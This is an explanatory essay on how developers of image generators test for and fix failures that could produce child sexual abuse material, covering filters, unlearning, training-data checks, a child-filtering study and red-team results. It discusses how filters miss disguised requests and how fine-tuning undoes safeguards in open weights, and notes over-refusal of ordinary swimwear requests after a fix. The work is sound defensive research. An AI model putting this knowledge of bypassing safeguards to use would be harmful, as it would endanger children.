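Suppose a company tests a new image-editing tool on photographs of consenting adult volunteers, and the tool undresses the person in 9 of 300 attempts. The company's rules forbid such edits, and the same failure with a child's photograph would produce CSAM.

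The team first has to reproduce the failure, because image generators start from random noise and a single failure could be chance. It repeats the nine requests on the same version with the same filters and records how often each one fails. Repeating the requests is straightforward with adult volunteers. If the original failure was an accidental sexual image of a child, repeating it could be a crime, so the team has to find a lawful request that fails in the same way.

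An American company can't easily hand this testing to someone else. Hotlines such as NCMEC are allowed to hold CSAM but can't directly test whether a model can make it, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, the conference version of their paper on open problems in child safety. Police can run such tests, but they may lack the money or the technical expertise.

The team then grades each failure for severity. It also helps to record how the model responded to the request, because a model that obscures part of the picture needs a different correction from one that complies fully. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes tests of the company's open-weight image models in which human labellers noted whether a model had ignored a request, cropped the picture or obscured part of it. The company used these notes to refine its training.

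To find out which layer failed, the team can rerun the nine requests with the filters switched on one at a time. Perhaps the request filter let all nine through, the model produced the images, and the image filter missed them because the team had tuned it only on newly generated scenes, not on edited photographs. Fixing any one of these layers might have stopped the images. A filter is the quickest to fix, and Thorn suggests adding a rule that blocks the request that got through and variants of it. That may be enough for a hosted tool, but a developer that plans to publish the weights has to fix the model.

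The team should then retest the model on the nine original requests and close variants of them, such as different wordings and different photographs. It should withhold some of the variants from whoever builds the fix, so that nobody can tune the fix to them.

Outside testers manually attacked the image generator in GPT-4o, and OpenAI (2025) turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test that it could rerun on its safety system. The test measured whether the system produced anything that broke the rules and whether it refused requests it should have accepted.

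Results are often mixed. After a fix, the editing tool might fail on none of the original requests but on 4 of 300 related ones that the team didn't know about. It might also refuse 6% of ordinary requests from a swimwear retailer, up from 1%, which would annoy paying customers. I expect most disagreements inside a company to be about results like these, because people would quickly agree that a tool that fails half the time needs more work.

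Publishing test results doesn't determine whether a model is released. Kale and colleagues note that disclosing safeguards only works if release depends on having them, and that developers can still release models with no safeguards against CSAM. The EU's new ban has made releasing such models in Europe much riskier.

### How reports of misuse start the next round

Thorn wants companies to let users report harmful output from inside the product, and wants platforms that host other people's models to accept reports about the models themselves. A report then goes through the same steps as a test finding, except that trained staff must first report and preserve the picture as the law requires, because it may be illegal. Engineers can usually work without seeing the picture, using the model version, the request and a record of which filters let it through. They turn these into a lawful test and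 add it to the fixed set that every later version has to pass.

A report of real misuse can be more useful than many invented requests because it shows what an offender did. Kale and colleagues recommend that companies share hostile requests through trusted programmes, so that when one service fails, the others can test for the same failure.

Developers of open-weight models get fewer reports and can do less with them. Black Forest Labs watches the open developer community for misuse, takes reports by email and sends takedown requests to sites that misuse its models. These steps may limit the damage from the current model, but the company can fix the problem itself only in its next release.

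### Five fixes compared

| Fix | What it changes | How it fails | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing CSAM from training data | What the model learns from directly | Detectors miss some images, and the model may still combine separate concepts | Lasts until someone fine-tunes the model on such material |
| Separating children from adult sexual content | Which concepts the model can combine | Detectors miss some images, and related harmless concepts suffer | Lasts until someone fine-tunes the missing concept back in |
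| Training the model to refuse | How the model responds to a request | The ability may remain, and an unfamiliar request may still reach it | Comes with the weights, but further training can undo it |
| Removing a learned concept | What the model produces for that concept | Hostile requests may recover it | Comes with the weights, but with no guarantee that the concept is gone |
| Filtering requests and outputs | What reaches the model and the user | Filters miss disguised requests and unusual images | The person running the copy can leave the filters out |

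Changing the training data means training a new model, or at least repeating much of the training. A developer that discovers a failure a month before launch will rarely do this. It will instead adjust the filters, train the finished model to respond differently, and clean the data for the next generation.

Developers train an image model to refuse by returning something harmless, such as a clothed figure, rather than by replying in words as a chatbot does. Black Forest Labs does several rounds of this training, covering written requests and uploaded photographs. It costs much less than training a new model from scratch, and because it changes the model itself, it doesn't rely on a separate filter.

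Unlearning goes further by trying to erase a learned concept from the model. Researchers can do this with only a written description of the concept, so nobody has to handle abuse images. But these methods make it only probable that the concept is gone, and hostile requests can sometimes bring it back.

Kale and colleagues argue that CSAM calls for exact unlearning, which guarantees that the abuse images have no effect on the model's output. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without those images, which can be prohibitively expensive. If an outsider found the images, the original developer may not cooperate. Exact unlearning also wouldn't remove any ability to produce CSAM that comes from combining lawful pictures, so a developer could meet this standard and still have an unsafe model.

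Filters are the easiest safeguard to update, and a company can improve them every day without changing the model. But most developers can't lawfully obtain the material they need to build and test good filters.

### Checking training data since LAION-5B

Developers have a historical reason to check their data. They trained popular image generators on LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to billions of captioned pictures on the web. Its creators had tried to remove CSAM by comparing pictures with hashes of known abuse images and by searching for keywords. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that abuse images had got through these checks.

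Before Thiel's study, a developer could plausibly assume that any abusive output came from combining innocent pictures. The study showed that models might also have learned from photographs of real abuse. Companies may therefore have used records of survivors' abuse to build their products.

LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and later published a cleaned version. This helped developers who had not yet trained on the original, but it did not change the models already in circulation or remove the copies others had already downloaded.

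Checking training data has since become more common, at least among companies that describe their methods. Thorn's 2024 guidance begins with where training data comes from and how to remove abuse material from it. Black Forest Labs joined the Internet Watch Foundation in March 2025, according to IWF (2025), and says it uses the partnership to filter known CSAM from its training data. McDowell explains that Runway combines hash matching with classifiers and language models, and excludes sexual content involving adults as well as children. Amazon's many reports to NCMEC from scans of its training data suggest that the problem continued after LAION-5B.

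Neither hashes nor classifiers catch everything, so no developer can be sure that its data is free of CSAM. Kale and colleagues list as an open problem whether removing, say, 99.9% of the CSAM would stop a model from learning to produce it, and researchers can't lawfully test this directly.

### What happened when researchers filtered out children

Large companies had pledged to follow Thorn's advice on separating children from adult sexual content in training data, but nobody had measured whether removing children from the data works. Creţu and colleagues tested this as closely as the law allowed. Their December 2025 study is the most thorough evaluation so far of any single defence in this area.

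Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children from the training data. They counted anyone under 18 and included drawings and pictures that show only part of a body, since a model might learn a child's shape from a sculpture and the texture of skin from somewhere else. Earlier researchers had removed every picture of a person, which worked, but few customers want an image generator that can't draw people. Removing adult sexual content is hard because people disagree about what counts. One developer had left out the images that software rated most likely to be pornographic, but others later showed that its models could still generate explicit pictures.

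The researchers tried several kinds of detector to find children in the pictures automatically. Some estimated the age of each face or body, some searched the caption for words from lists of up to 556 terms, and some used an AI model's answers about the picture, the caption or both. The researchers tested the detectors on labelled samples from two datasets, one with 2.3 million pictures of all kinds and one with 34.3 million pictures that contain faces.

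| Best detector using | Children missed, smaller dataset | False alarms, smaller dataset | Children missed, larger dataset | False alarms, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 41.2% | 5.9% | 32.5% | 7.0% |
| Images only | 12.1% | 10.9% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Both | 6.1% | 35.0% | 7.6% | 13.3% |

Captions alone don't reliably show which pictures contain children. In the smaller dataset, searching captions for just "child" or "children" found about one in ten of the pictures with a child, presumably because people caption photographs with names, places and occasions.

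The best detector for the larger dataset needed too much computing power to run on all 34.3 million pictures. The researchers used a less demanding one that missed 12.7% of pictures of children and still took eight graphics processors nine days to run. They estimated that filtering left at least 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and about 519,000 in the larger one. It also removed more than a quarter of each dataset, mostly because of false alarms.

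Even a small miss rate leaves many images in a large dataset. A filter that removes 94% of ten million images leaves 600,000. To leave only 10,000, it would have to remove 99.9%. Commercial datasets are larger. Black Forest Labs (2026) reports that it trained its FLUX 3 model on more than a billion images. If 7% of a billion images showed children, as in the smaller dataset, a filter that removed 94% of them would leave 4.2 million.

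The number of examples left in the training data matters more than the percentage removed, because a model needs only enough examples to learn from. Kale and colleagues showed this with another harmless pair of concepts. They trained models on photographs of blonde people and of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. Once there were enough examples, the models could generate images of blonde people in glasses.

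To measure the effect of filtering, Creţu and colleagues trained two models from scratch for each dataset, one on all the pictures and one on those left after filtering. They kept everything else as similar as possible. They then tried to use each model to generate a child wearing glasses, their stand-in for CSAM.

Filtering lowered people's confidence that a picture showed a child in glasses by 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for the smaller dataset and 2.1 for the larger, enough to turn a typical rating from a mild yes into a mild no. The children's average apparent age also rose from seven and a half to about 15, though a 15-year-old is still legally a child.

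The researchers also simulated a perfect filter by asking an existing model for a Pokémon character released after the model was trained, so the training data couldn't have included it. None of their written requests produced the character. A perfect filter, if one could be built, might therefore protect a hosted model quite well.

When filtering was imperfect, models still produced the combination within about a dozen attempts. Even after perfect filtering, people able to retrain a model could restore most or all of what the filter had removed.

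Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters offer limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. I think "limited" understates the benefit to a hosted service that also monitors its users, because each extra attempt a user needs is another chance to catch them. If monitoring catches one hostile request in five, someone who needs three attempts has about a 49% chance of being caught at least once, and someone who needs twelve has about a 93% chance. This assumes that the company can link the attempts to one person and that each attempt has the same independent chance of detection. The researchers tested filtering alone and call for studies of how it works alongside other defences.

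Filtering also damaged harmless abilities. The model trained on the larger filtered dataset had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground photographs with faces include a child. Requests for a "mother" produced older women. Standard measures of image quality mostly failed to detect these changes, and the researchers found them only by testing individual concepts. Switching to a filter with fewer false alarms removed some of the side effects on the larger dataset but created new ones on the smaller dataset.

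One proposal is to find out which pictures of children in the training data contribute to a model's ability to produce abuse material. A picture of a distant child on a beach may contribute very little. If so, developers could focus on detecting the pictures that do contribute and keep more of the rest.

### Why released weights need a different fix

The filters, account bans and logs of a hosted service don't apply to people who download the model's weights and run it themselves. A developer can include filters with the download, as Black Forest Labs does. The company's licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires users to run the filters or review the output by hand, and Black Forest Labs says it may check at random that known businesses comply. This rule is sensible for businesses but is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

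Released weights include any repairs made to the model itself, but anyone who can fine-tune a copy can try to undo them. Copies downloaded before a repair don't receive it. Because most AI-generated abuse material comes from open models, Kale and colleagues rank making models resistant to harmful fine-tuning among the most urgent problems.

How much resistance would be enough? Creţu and colleagues suggest estimating how long a given attacker would need:

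time to success = *t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q*

where *t*₁ is the time needed to alter the model, *t*₂ is the time needed to generate and check one image, and *Q* is the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of success. A developer chooses a minimum time, which could be as long as 20 years, and asks whether the total exceeds it.

For a hosted model that nobody can alter, *t*₁ is zero, so the delay depends on *Q*. If each image takes ten seconds, delaying an attacker for a year requires a *Q* of about three million. That means a failure rate of roughly one in a million, which is too low for most test teams to confirm. For an open-weight model, the researchers say the aim should be a *t*₁ comparable to the time needed to train a model from scratch; current models fall far short of this.

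One line of research tries to build models that stop working properly when someone fine-tunes them for a forbidden purpose. Researchers first proposed such "self-destructing" models for classifiers and have since explored similar ideas for image generators. Kale and colleagues identify three obstacles to using them against CSAM:

- Many of the methods need examples of the forbidden task during training, and developers can't lawfully train on CSAM.
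- A useful model should still let people fine-tune it on children's portraits, or on lawful adult content, while blocking the two together. Researchers have barely explored this.
- Few methods deal with adaptors, which offenders often use in place of full fine-tuning.

They want methods that don't require access to the harmful material, and suggest that developers work with hotlines and police until such methods exist. Researchers could also make progress on the second obstacle now by using a harmless pair of concepts. They could try to build a model that people can fine-tune on blonde hair or on glasses, but not on both.

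Until such methods work, the only dependable answer to a serious failure is to withhold the weights.

### Published before-and-after results

Black Forest Labs has published the clearest evidence that testing can make the next version safer. It hired an outside company, Cinder, to test early, intermediate and final versions of its five open-weight FLUX.2 models for CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. Training designed to prevent these images cut the number of vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. In the same tests, which used about 3,800 requests in total, the final models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models.

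According to its model card for FLUX.2 [dev], Black Forest Labs gave outside testers unfinished versions of the model, trained it further in response to what they found, and commissioned a final test before approving the release. The final test, which included comparisons with other models, used about 2,800 requests.

These are good results, and few competitors have published anything comparable, but the company leaves out a lot. It combines its figures for CSAM and intimate images of adults, so readers can't tell how much the model improved on either. It gives reductions without failure rates, so a 98% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 1% or from 5% to 0.1%. It doesn't say whether the final test used new requests or ones the developers had already trained against. It also doesn't explain what legal arrangements covered the outputs that labellers classified as potential CSAM.

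Other developers' figures are harder to use. Anthropic's scores can be compared across successive models, but the improvement in long conversations came from a system prompt, not the model itself. OpenAI still combines its safety categories when it tests newer image models, so those scores can't show whether child safety improved.

Black Forest Labs also acknowledges that its evaluation couldn't directly measure whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning. It expects them to be harder to remove than those of other models, which may be true, but it offers no measurement. A developer could test this lawfully by suppressing a harmless concept in the same way, then measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the concept back in a copy of the model.
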